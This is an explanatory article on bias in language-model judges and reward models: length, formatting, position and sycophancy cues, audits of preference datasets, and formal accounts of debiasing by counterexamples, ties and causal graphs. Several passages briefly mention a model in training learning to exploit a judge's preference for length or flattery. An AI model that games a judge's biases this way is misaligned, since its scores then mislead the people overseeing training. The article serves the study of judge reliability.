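# Debiased preference data and evaluator tuning as a defence against bias in language-model judges

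## How language models are trained to judge, and what counts as a bias

A language-model judge, also called an evaluator, is a language model that scores another model's answer or chooses the better of two answers. Using one is known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Judges are useful because much of what people ask a chatbot, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, has no single right answer that a program could check. Older metrics, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, do badly on such tasks, and human evaluation is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether a strong model could replace human evaluators. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

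The same study found that verdicts shift with things unrelated to quality, such as the order in which the judge reads the answers. Developers can try to remove this effect by changing the training examples or the training method. How well this can work depends on what judges do and what their training rewards.

Judges rank systems by picking the better of two chatbots' answers to each question in a set. They also label training data by marking which responses are better or worse. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that these labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Judges also supply reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, describes a typical arrangement. The judge reads the question, the report and one criterion, then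 returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the training code divides by 4 to get a component of the reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its V3 model judge answers to open-ended questions for its own training, taking a vote over several judgments.

Often a judge sits at both ends of the process. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini supplies the judgments behind the reward, and its larger sibling GPT-4.1 then grades the trained model on benchmarks. If two such judges both favour long answers, training can raise the benchmark score without making the answers any better. (Two of the benchmarks in that work adjust their scores for length, which is a partial guard.)

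### Generative judges and reward models

A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after written reasoning. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One assistant repeats itself about the money supply, while the other gives a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, wrote that the first answer was repetitive and short of clear examples, and that the second was more helpful, relevant and detailed. The output can also be shorter, as in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), where the judge chooses A, B or a tie. A model in training then earns a reward of 1 if its answer is at least as good as a reference answer and 0 if it is worse.

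A reward model, which some papers call a discriminative judge, outputs one number per answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which a small layer added to a language model turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. Given the Federal Reserve question, such a model might score the first answer 0.5 and the second 2.0. These numbers are invented, and the scores have meaning only relative to each other. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

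Reward models and generative judges are open to different biases. A reward model normally reads one answer at a time, so it cannot favour an answer for its position. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a study of a newer design called the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed option without writing text, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) left reward models out of their bias tests because five of the nine tests alter the order of the answers or refer to them by label. A reward model's scores also always form a consistent ranking, while a generative judge's verdicts may not. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that a judge may grade one answer 5 and another 4 when it sees them separately, yet prefer the second when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to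 C.

In return, a generative judge leaves reasoning that a person can inspect. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) presents one case that misled a reward model, while a generative judge that wrote out principles and critiques did better. The generative judge's developers chose that case, and the paper also includes one where the generative judge failed because it couldn't assess real-time data.

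### Preference pairs and what training does with them

Both designs are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of an instruction and two answers, with the better answer labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The standard method for training a reward model on these pairs is based on a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default method.

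The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a hidden positive strength p. The probability that item i beats item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j), so an item three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Strengths must stay positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so the usual step is to write each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score s. The probability then simplifies to σ(s_i − s_j), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

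loss = −log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the instruction, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected answer, s(x, y) the score the reward model gives answer y, and log the natural logarithm. With the invented scores of 2.0 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the difference is 1.5, which gives the recorded choice a probability of about 0.82 and a loss of about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss has the most effect on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and very little on pairs that it already separates widely in the right order.

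Two features of this formula matter for bias. First, it uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Second, it has no term for why one answer won, so any property of the text that raises the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones will lower the loss, whether or not people would call it quality. The usual practice also discards how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one get the same label. Lambert reports that Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss to keep that information but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

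Generative judges learn by other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a judge to reproduce example judgments by raising the probability of each next token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a better and a worse judgment for the same prompt and shifts probability towards the better one, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning lets the judge write its own judgments and makes the ones that earn reward more likely. The reward typically depends on whether the verdict matches a known label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a move roughly from prompting alone to supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and more recently to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes the latest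 step partly to the hope that a judge that reasons in detail will be less biased.

### Bias and error

In the Federal Reserve example, the better answer was also longer and more neatly organised. GPT-4's verdict was right, but it would have reached the same verdict if it had judged by length alone. One verdict on one pair isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4 responded to quality or length, so bias has to be defined by what would happen to the verdict if the length changed and the quality stayed the same.

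Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, supply such a definition. A judge J receives an instruction x, a set of answers, and a context C, meaning everything else in the prompt that frames the judgment. Let Q_i be the quality of answer i as a response to x. Let Z_i be its irrelevant attributes, such as tone, length or formatting. For two answers, an ideal judge computes

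J = f(Q₁, Q₂)

where f is whatever rule turns qualities into a verdict. Actual judges behave more like

J = f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C).

A judge is biased when changes in Z or C systematically change its verdict while the qualities stay fixed. We call the features that do this "cues", meaning features of an answer or its presentation that should not affect the verdict.

A bias is systematic, so it does not include the random inconsistency of a generative judge that may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Lukassen and colleagues account for this inconsistency by sending each original prompt twice. They take the share of verdicts that change with the cue and subtract the share that change when the prompt is simply repeated.

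A judgment error, unlike a bias, is a wrong verdict that comes from misjudging Q itself through a lack of knowledge or reasoning. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with the question "What is the square root of 36?" The chosen answer gives 6, and the rejected answer gives 7, explaining that 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36. A judge that accepts the second answer has failed to detect the false arithmetic. Length and layout don't explain the mistake, because both answers are short, plain and confident.

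By this definition, some of the "biases" in the literature are errors, and Zhou and colleagues name two. One is fallacy oversight, the tendency to ignore broken reasoning, which appears in CALM, a benchmark of twelve bias types by Ye and colleagues. Lukassen and colleagues keep fallacy oversight in their list of biases but reverse the scoring for that test alone. The CALM test damages the reasoning of the better answer, which changes its quality, so an unbiased judge ought to change its verdict.

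The other is familiar knowledge bias, from a benchmark called EvalBiasBench. The example asks for an explanation of the sentence "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The good answer says that the awkwardness remained, while the bad one says that the speaker overcame nerves and started a conversation, as the common idiom about breaking the ice would suggest. Zhou and colleagues count a preference for the bad answer as a misunderstanding, and therefore an error. This case seems less clear-cut, because if a judge reliably favours whatever resembles a common phrase, familiarity is working much like a cue and could be classed under Z.

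Zheng and colleagues reported another case that is hard to classify. They listed weak grading of mathematics as a limit on ability, separate from the biases. Yet GPT-4 failed to grade some elementary problems that it could solve when asked on their own, because the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Neither a lack of knowledge nor any obvious cue explains this failure.

The distinction still matters because errors and biases have different remedies. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reference solution to compare against, its failures on a small set of maths gradings fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. A reference solution supplies missing knowledge about Q, but it gives a judge no particular reason to stop favouring long answers when both answers are correct. If a benchmark mixes errors with biases, a judge can score higher by getting better at arithmetic, and the judge's developers may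 then report that they have reduced bias.

The weak point of the definition is Q, which nobody observes directly. Researchers approximate it with human labels or the opinion of a stronger model, which is itself a judge. The boundary between Q and Z also depends on the task. For example, numbered steps are useful in a recipe but only decoration in a one-line answer. Zhou and colleagues encountered this problem when they had a model produce attractively formatted but inferior answers. For the message "I want to argue with you", the formatted answer was a useful guide to arguing well, and its substance was better than that of the answer it was supposed to lose to, so they discarded the pair.

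### The main cues

Most of the work on retraining judges concerns a handful of biases:

- Position bias: the judge favours an answer because it comes first, or because it comes last.
- Length bias, also called verbosity bias: the judge favours the longer answer, even where a shorter one is clearer or more accurate.
- Style bias: the judge favours fluent prose or handsome formatting, such as headings and bold type, over better content.
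- Concreteness bias: the judge favours specific figures and technical terms, whether or not they are right.
- Sycophancy bias: the judge favours an answer that agrees with the user or flatters them.
- Self-preference bias: the judge favours answers that it wrote itself.

Names vary between papers. Zhou and colleagues call the formatting half of style bias "beauty bias". *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) credits Wu and Aji with the fluency half, a preference for eloquent but less accurate answers. Judges also respond to fake citations, a confident or emotional tone, claims that most people prefer one answer, and statements about the writer's gender or race. Zhou and colleagues sort twelve types of bias into four groups, depending on whether the cue is in the surface of the answer, the surrounding context, the layout of the comparison, or a mention of identity.

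Self-preference is not among their twelve biases, and it is the hardest to fit to the definition. Zheng and colleagues, who called it self-enhancement bias, found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a higher win rate than humans did, but they did not conclude that the bias was real. Holding Q fixed is difficult when testing for this bias. A researcher can swap the order of two answers without changing their wording, but it is hard to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without making it better or worse.

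### What retraining is meant to achieve

Some remedies do not change the judge itself. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and counted an answer as the winner only if it won both times. The adjusted version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a judge to rank chatbots, corrects its scores for length, and the adjusted version of Arena-Hard corrects for length and for Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. These remedies are sensible and take little effort, but each deals only with the cues its designers named. A correction to a leaderboard also comes too late for a model in training, which has already received the judge's individual verdicts as reward and can learn to exploit whatever the judge favours.

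One way to retrain a judge against a bias is to add counterexamples to its training data, pairs in which the rejected answer carries the cue that judges tend to favour. If the cue is length, the chosen answer might say only "0.9 is greater than 0.11", while the rejected one describes a detailed examination of the decimals and concludes that 0.11 is greater. A judge that scores by length gets this pair wrong, and the loss pushes it away from scoring that way. Another way is to change the objective or the model's structure, for instance by splitting a reward model's score into a part for length and a part for everything else, and keeping only the second.

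The target in either case is a judge whose verdict stays the same when a cue such as length changes but quality does not. If the long answer loses in every added pair, a judge can fit the new data by marking long answers down. It would then do well on a test where the long answer is always the worse one. By the formal definition it would still be as biased as before, but against long answers, because its verdict would still change with length while quality stayed fixed.

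## What audits of preference data show

A judge can learn from any property that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, so researchers can look for such properties before training. They pick a feature, such as word count or the presence of a bulleted list, measure it in both answers of every pair, and check whether the chosen answers have more of it. A consistent difference is a skew in the data. Counting alone can't show whether the skew reflects a bias, because the chosen answers may also be better.

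### Length

The simplest audit is to count how often the longer answer is the preferred one. If length had nothing to do with the labels, this would happen half the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the rate for three datasets popular at the time. It was 55.7% for WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the labels came from upvotes. It was 63.1% for RLCD, a synthetic dataset in which a language model wrote the answers from different prompts, some with an instruction to be unhelpful. The prompts determined the labels, without anyone comparing the answers.

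These are modest numbers. Someone who ignored content entirely would agree with the WebGPT annotators only slightly more often than a coin would.

Chosen answers are also longer on average than rejected ones in more recent datasets. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found this in all four large collections they examined. Chosen answers were 13% longer in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and 20% longer in a set of user votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. They were 36% longer in the comparisons behind the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where GPT-4 is the judge.

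Not every preference dataset has a large length gap between chosen and rejected answers. In the one that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected answers 940, and the two answers in most pairs are close in length. A few very long answers can also be enough to create a gap in the averages.

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, examined the training sets of existing judges. In most of them, the chosen answer was more often the longer one. They designed their own training set, also called OffsetBias, so that the chosen answer was more often the shorter one.

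### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues also counted bold text, lists, emojis and other surface features. The table gives the average number of words per answer and the percentage of answers with each feature. Figures for chosen answers come before the slash, and those for rejected answers come after it. The RLHFlow collection is a cleaned mixture of many open datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Words | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
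|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | Users | 192 / 160 | 7.6 / 4.5 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.5 / 15.8 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 23.3 / 21.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 22.5 / 24.0 |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.4 / 1.7 | 15.0 / 10.8 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 15.4 / 15.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that humans and GPT-4 both favour length, bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. Their figures only partly support this, and the evidence that GPT-4's preference is stronger comes mostly from AlpacaEval. Bold text there is about 2.5 times as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones, compared with 1.7 times in the human votes from Arena. The ratio for lists is about 1.2 in AlpacaEval, Arena and UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback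 also has a smaller length gap than the human votes, and its rejected answers contain slightly more exclamation marks than its chosen ones.

AlpacaEval is an awkward source for comparing users' preferences with GPT-4's, because one answer in each pair comes from GPT-4 and the other from one of 258 models under test. The gap therefore partly reflects how GPT-4's writing differs from that of the other models. A proper comparison would need users and GPT-4 to label the same pairs.

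Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback is less skewed because its makers had GPT-4 score each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, then used the average to pick the winner. That seems plausible, but these counts can't separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the answers themselves.

Counting only the pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it gives a sharper measure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which many leading open reward models are trained on. When only one answer had list-style formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

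### Agreement with the user

No program can count flattery the way it counts words, so audits of sycophancy need a language model to read the answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that the AI company Anthropic collected. For each pair GPT-4 noted which answer was more truthful, more empathetic, more in line with the user's beliefs and so on, for 23 features. Sharma and colleagues then fitted this model:

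P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if neither does. The fit estimates the weight αᵢ. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the difference in scores split into 23 interpretable parts. On held-out pairs, the fitted model predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, compared with roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

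No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always at the top. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

Users are often right, so a rater who rewards agreement isn't necessarily rewarding flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model classify the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and score how far each answer agreed with them. They then took the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more than its rival and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF (35.5% minus 24.9%), 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with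 annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

Splitting the pairs by the type of claim changes the picture:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues interpret their results as weakening the simple explanation that annotators generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than it fits Chatbot Arena, where the gap for invalid moral claims is larger than the gap for valid factual ones. The figures for individual types of claim warrant some caution, since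 a type needed only 100 examples to be reported.

Agreeing with a claim is only one way to please a user. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and dispreferred answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

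### Human labels and model labels

Human raters respond to cues as well. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study in which people rated written and spoken answers, reports that ratings were affected by the order of the answers, their length, and how far the rater was through the session. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public arena for comparing chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting, and that a faster answer may seem more reliable. It does not estimate how much these possible biases affect its data.

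Bharadwaj and colleagues measured human preferences more directly by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then asking three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. People favoured list-formatted versions about as often as reward models did. They were split roughly evenly over flattering versions, but proprietary language models acting as judges preferred those about 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human raters with a model would keep the preference for lists in the labels and add a preference for flattery.

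Models also affect preference data by writing the answers. Park and colleagues note that most of the chosen answers in the training sets of existing judges come from GPT-4, which tends to write at length. If GPT-4 usually wrote the chosen answer and not the rejected one, its writing habits predict the label, whether or not the labeller cared about them. Park and colleagues suggest this is probably why many judges do badly when the worse answer is longer, but they didn't test it separately from other differences between those judges. They built their own dataset with this explanation in mind, and GPT-4 wrote most of its rejected answers.

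It's often hard to tell whose preferences a dataset records. Park and colleagues describe their baseline training data as 268,000 examples of human preference, but about 164,000 of these come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 assigned the scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise attribute the 65.5% preference for structured answers in the Skywork collection to human annotators. But the collection includes OffsetBias, whose makers had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 write deliberately bad answers, then labelled those answers as worse. The skew in Skywork is real, and a reward model can learn from it, but it doesn't reflect human preferences alone.

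Preference leakage can occur when a system is judged by the model that wrote its training data, or by a closely related model. The system picks up the writing habits of the model that wrote the data, and the judge rewards those habits because it or a related model shares them. Unlike in plain self-preference, the judge did not write the answers it is grading. Counts of words and lists could easily miss preference leakage, because the shared habits may not be ones an auditor thought to count.

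### When a skew is a bias

The number of comparisons the longer answer wins doesn't by itself show whether raters have a length bias. Suppose it wins 600 of 1,000 hypothetical comparisons. Unbiased raters would produce that count if they were always right and the longer answer was better in 600 pairs. Raters with a length bias would produce the same count if the longer answer was better in only 500 pairs and they picked it in all of those, plus 100 where the shorter answer was better. Singhal and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own figures, since a longer answer may be more informative.

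The two cases differ in quality, so an auditor has to hold quality fixed. One approach is to take pairs of equal quality and check whether the longer answer wins more than half of them. Another is to compare the error rate when the shorter answer is better with the error rate when the longer one is. The biased raters above are wrong in 100 of the 500 pairs where the shorter answer is better, and in none where the longer one is. Both approaches need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on length, which rules out a second judge with the same length bias.

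Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly do this by separating valid claims from invalid ones, since agreement with a false claim is hard to defend as quality. They also point out that even a justified skew can cause harm. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters will rightly prefer answers that agree, but a model trained on those labels may learn that agreement itself is rewarded.

Quality isn't the only thing that varies along with length. Long answers may also have more headings, more jargon or a stronger model behind them. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, deals with some of this by adding style to the statistical model that turns votes into rankings. With length alone, the model becomes

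P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + βd )

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, and β is the estimated pull of length on voters. The full version also includes the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The idea is that each model's strength should then no longer include what it gained by writing more. The weakness is that β can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If voters reward longer answers because they contain more information, the correction removes some real quality along with the bias.

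A more direct approach is to build matched pairs of answers that differ in one controlled feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgments on such pairs, and the results show how misleading ordinary data can be. In the Skywork sample, answers with more jargon were more likely to be chosen. The association between jargon and human preference was lower in the matched pairs, while the association for list formatting was substantially higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference, whereas in ordinary data it appears alongside other uncontrolled features.

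Two preference datasets whose answers are equally good and equally long can still differ in skew if their raters or instructions differ. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were asked to choose as if they had written the request themselves, while Chatbot Arena records the votes of people who did write it.

Even an accurate count of a feature in preference data may not predict what a judge will learn from that data. Zhang and colleagues tested several trained judges on pairs that were identical except for one formatting feature, and compared the results with each judge's training data. For FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow mixture, the test results match the data well. Emojis and exclamation marks are slightly more common in that mixture's rejected answers, and FsfairX preferred the version with emojis only 15% of the time and the version with exclamation marks 28.5% of the time. It preferred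 bold text 95.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report the same consistency for Zephyr, a chatbot trained by DPO on UltraFeedback, but their own figures show mismatches. Zephyr preferred the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time, although UltraFeedback's rejected answers contain more of them. It showed no preference for or against lists, although they are clearly more common in the chosen answers.

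## Formal accounts of how a judge learns the wrong cue

Predicting a judge's behaviour from an audit takes a model of how training turns a skew into a preference.

If annotators chose the longer answer in 70 of 100 preference pairs, and the judge's assessment of quality matches their choice 75% of the time, the judge can use both length and quality to predict the label. The Bradley-Terry loss does not favour either signal.

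Assume that the signals are independent given the label, so that the reading is equally reliable whether the longer or the shorter answer won. Each signal then gets a weight equal to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

- quality: ln(75/25) = ln 3 = 1.10
- length: ln(70/30) = ln(7/3) = 0.85

The judge adds the weights when both signals favour the same answer and subtracts them when they conflict, and the sigmoid turns the result into a probability. If the answer that reads better is also longer, the total is 1.95 and its probability of winning is 0.88. If it is shorter, the total is 0.25 and the probability is 0.56, so the judge still picks it. The verdicts are therefore the same as if the judge ignored length, and it is right on the same 75 pairs. But its average loss is 0.50 instead of 0.56, so training selects the version that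 uses length.

On harder questions, the bias can change the verdict. If the reading is right only 65% of the time, its weight is ln(65/35) = 0.62, so length (still 0.85) outweighs it whenever the two disagree. The judge therefore picks the longer answer in every pair. That matches 70% of the labels, while the reading alone would match 65%, so on these data the more biased judge is also more accurate. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens if 80% of winning answers are longer.

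This can happen even when every label is correct. The weights would be the same if the longer answer really was better in all 70 of those pairs.

### Why more data does not help

Real answers have many more than two features, and these are rarely independent. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They divide the features into causal ones, which make an answer better, and spurious ones, which only accompany better answers in the training data. They analyse DPO, but for models of this form, the DPO loss and the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model are both logistic regressions on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' features.

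In this setting, a cue can gain weight through two mechanisms. The simpler one is mean bias, where chosen answers have more of the cue on average, as with the 70 longer winners. The first training step then raises the cue's weight. The other mechanism is correlation leakage, where the cue gains weight because it varies together with causal features. Leakage can occur even when the cue is equally common in chosen and rejected answers.

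Both mechanisms depend on the mix of pairs, not their number. A million pairs with the same 70% share would still give length a weight of 0.85, though the estimate would be more precise. If the judge later scores answers whose length and quality are no longer correlated, part of its error will remain however large the training set was. The exact formulas hold only for weighted sums and small differences in score, but Moya and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments with neural networks and language models.

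### Repairing the data

Since the weight on length comes from the pairs, a developer can change it by adding pairs. With 40 new pairs in which the shorter answer wins, the longer answer wins 70 of 140, and the weight on length is ln(70/70) = 0. With 75 new pairs, it wins 70 of 175, and the weight is ln(70/105) = −0.41. This negative weight is an over-correction, because the judge now penalises length, which it used to favour, instead of ignoring it. Given two equally good answers, this judge would give the longer one a 40% chance of winning.

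These figures assume that the added pairs leave the quality signal as reliable as before, but real counterexamples may make it less reliable. Suppose the 40 added pairs are so deceptive that the judge's reading of quality is right in only 20 of them. Length is still balanced, at 70 of 140, but the weights that minimise the loss are now 0.77 for quality and −0.12 for length. The judge's reading is now less reliable where the shorter answer wins, so a long answer that reads well deserves less trust than a short one that reads well. This effect, correlation leakage, causes a mild over-correction even though the data are balanced.

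The opposite happens if the added pairs are too easy. If the judge's reading of quality is right in all 40 added pairs, length keeps a weight of +0.34. The judge can get these pairs right on quality alone, so training on them does little to reduce its use of length. Counting how often the longer answer wins therefore isn't enough to check a repair, because the effect also depends on how hard the new pairs are for that judge.

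Moya and colleagues propose a different fix, which they call tie training. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in the cue, with the winner chosen at random. Adding 100 ties to the original 100 pairs would cut the weight on length from 0.85 to about 0.35, assuming the judge scores the tied answers as equal in quality. More ties would bring the weight closer to zero but never below it, since any penalty on length would make the judge wrong about the ties that the longer answer won.

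When there are several cues, the effect of a tie is less predictable. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of each tie and shows that a single tie can increase overall reliance on cues, because the model readjusts its other weights. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score. Picking the ties with the largest score gaps achieved similar reductions in reliance on cues with fewer ties than picking at random. Someone still has to establish that the two answers are equally good, using a measure that doesn't depend on length.

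### RRM's causal graph

RRM stands for robust reward model, and its starting point is a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps to determine the second. Liu and colleagues use these quantities:

- X is the prompt, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the two answers.
- S is the contextual signal, meaning how much better one answer meets the needs of the prompt. It depends on X, Y₁ and Y₂.
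- A is the artefact, which depends on the two answers alone. Examples are length, bold text and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:".
- C is the preference label. It depends on S and perhaps also on A.

A good judge should behave as if there were no arrow from A to C, but ordinary preference data can't always show whether the arrow exists. The proof uses the extreme case in which S and A are perfectly correlated. In the worked example, the answer that reads better would always be the longer one. Weights of 1.10 for quality and 0.85 for length would then give the same predictions, and therefore the same loss, as weights of 1.95 and 0 or of 0 and 1.95.

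If there is no arrow from A to C, then among pairs with the same S, the longer answer should win no more often than the shorter one. It also follows that the winner may change when the same two answers appear under a different prompt, although their lengths stay the same. RRM uses these implications to build extra training pairs from answers to other prompts. Liu and colleagues claim that training on these pairs removes the arrow, but their proof relies on labels that they assign by rule. For example, an answer written for the prompt always beats one written for another prompt.

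The graph also sorts features by whether they depend on the prompt, which isn't quite the same as whether they matter. For example, whether an answer flatters the user by agreeing with their mistaken belief depends on what the user wrote, so this agreement belongs to S and counts as a legitimate signal. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) redraws the graph around the human intention in the prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates factors that influence the true reward from factors that don't, and requires the score to stay the same when only the latter change. That requirement is close to Zhou and colleagues' definition of bias and would cover flattery, but it leaves open how to tell the two kinds of factor apart.

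### When data alone can identify quality

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) lists conditions that preference data must meet to show what causes an answer to win. The recorded label must be the one the annotator would give to those particular answers. No hidden factor may influence both which texts appear in the comparison and which answer wins. Users' goals can be such a factor if people who want brief answers also tend to write a certain kind of prompt. The data must also cover the relevant combinations of features, including long bad answers and short good ones, because no amount of data can separate the effects of two features that always appear together.

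The worked example meets the last condition, because the shorter answer won 30 times. But it also assumed something that a real dataset doesn't supply, namely that the judge already has a reading of quality separate from length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show what happens without that assumption. They study how an analyst might estimate a judge's length bias from its verdicts, using a model like Arena's correction for length, but with a separate quality for each answer. The log-odds that answer A beats answer B are

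θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B)

Here θ is an answer's unknown quality, x is its length, and c is the judge's length bias. Subtracting any number δ from c and adding δx to each answer's θ leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons can't determine c. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where the data contained no evidence about c, even after the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. Human labels would have the same problem, because the algebra doesn't depend on who made the choices.

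An analyst who fits this model still gets a number for c, but it depends on a prior assumption, typically that quality and length are uncorrelated. That assumption fails on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries scored by people, where longer summaries tended to be better. After correcting for length, the method found 0.43 of the best summaries, down from 0.52. On deliberately misleading pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, a correction for length and formatting raised one judge's agreement with the human labels from 0.58 to 0.86. Xu and colleagues used the human labels to fit that correction, so the result shows that the judge's preference for length was misplaced on those pairs, but it doesn't show that anyone could have detected this from the verdicts alone.

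Matched pairs, in which the same content is written once tersely and once at length, do identify c. The quality terms cancel, so the verdict depends only on length and position. With the same kinds of judges, this design produced clear evidence about c, and the evidence grew with the number of contents. The drawback is that someone has to create the pairs and make sure that the extra words add nothing.

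### Position bias and the architecture

A judge can learn position as a cue just as it can learn length. If the chosen answer came first in 70 of 100 pairs, coming first would also get a weight of 0.85. But the developer controls the order of the answers, and changing it can't change their quality. Xu and colleagues point out that this makes the position effect identifiable, unlike the length effect. *DIAL* (2026) similarly treats order as varying from one comparison to the next.

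If a developer includes every pair in both orders, the chosen answer comes first exactly half the time and position gets a weight of ln 1 = 0. Shuffling the order at random, as Liu and colleagues do, brings the weight close to zero with enough data. With only 100 pairs, the split could easily be 55 to 45 by chance, which would give a weight of 0.20.

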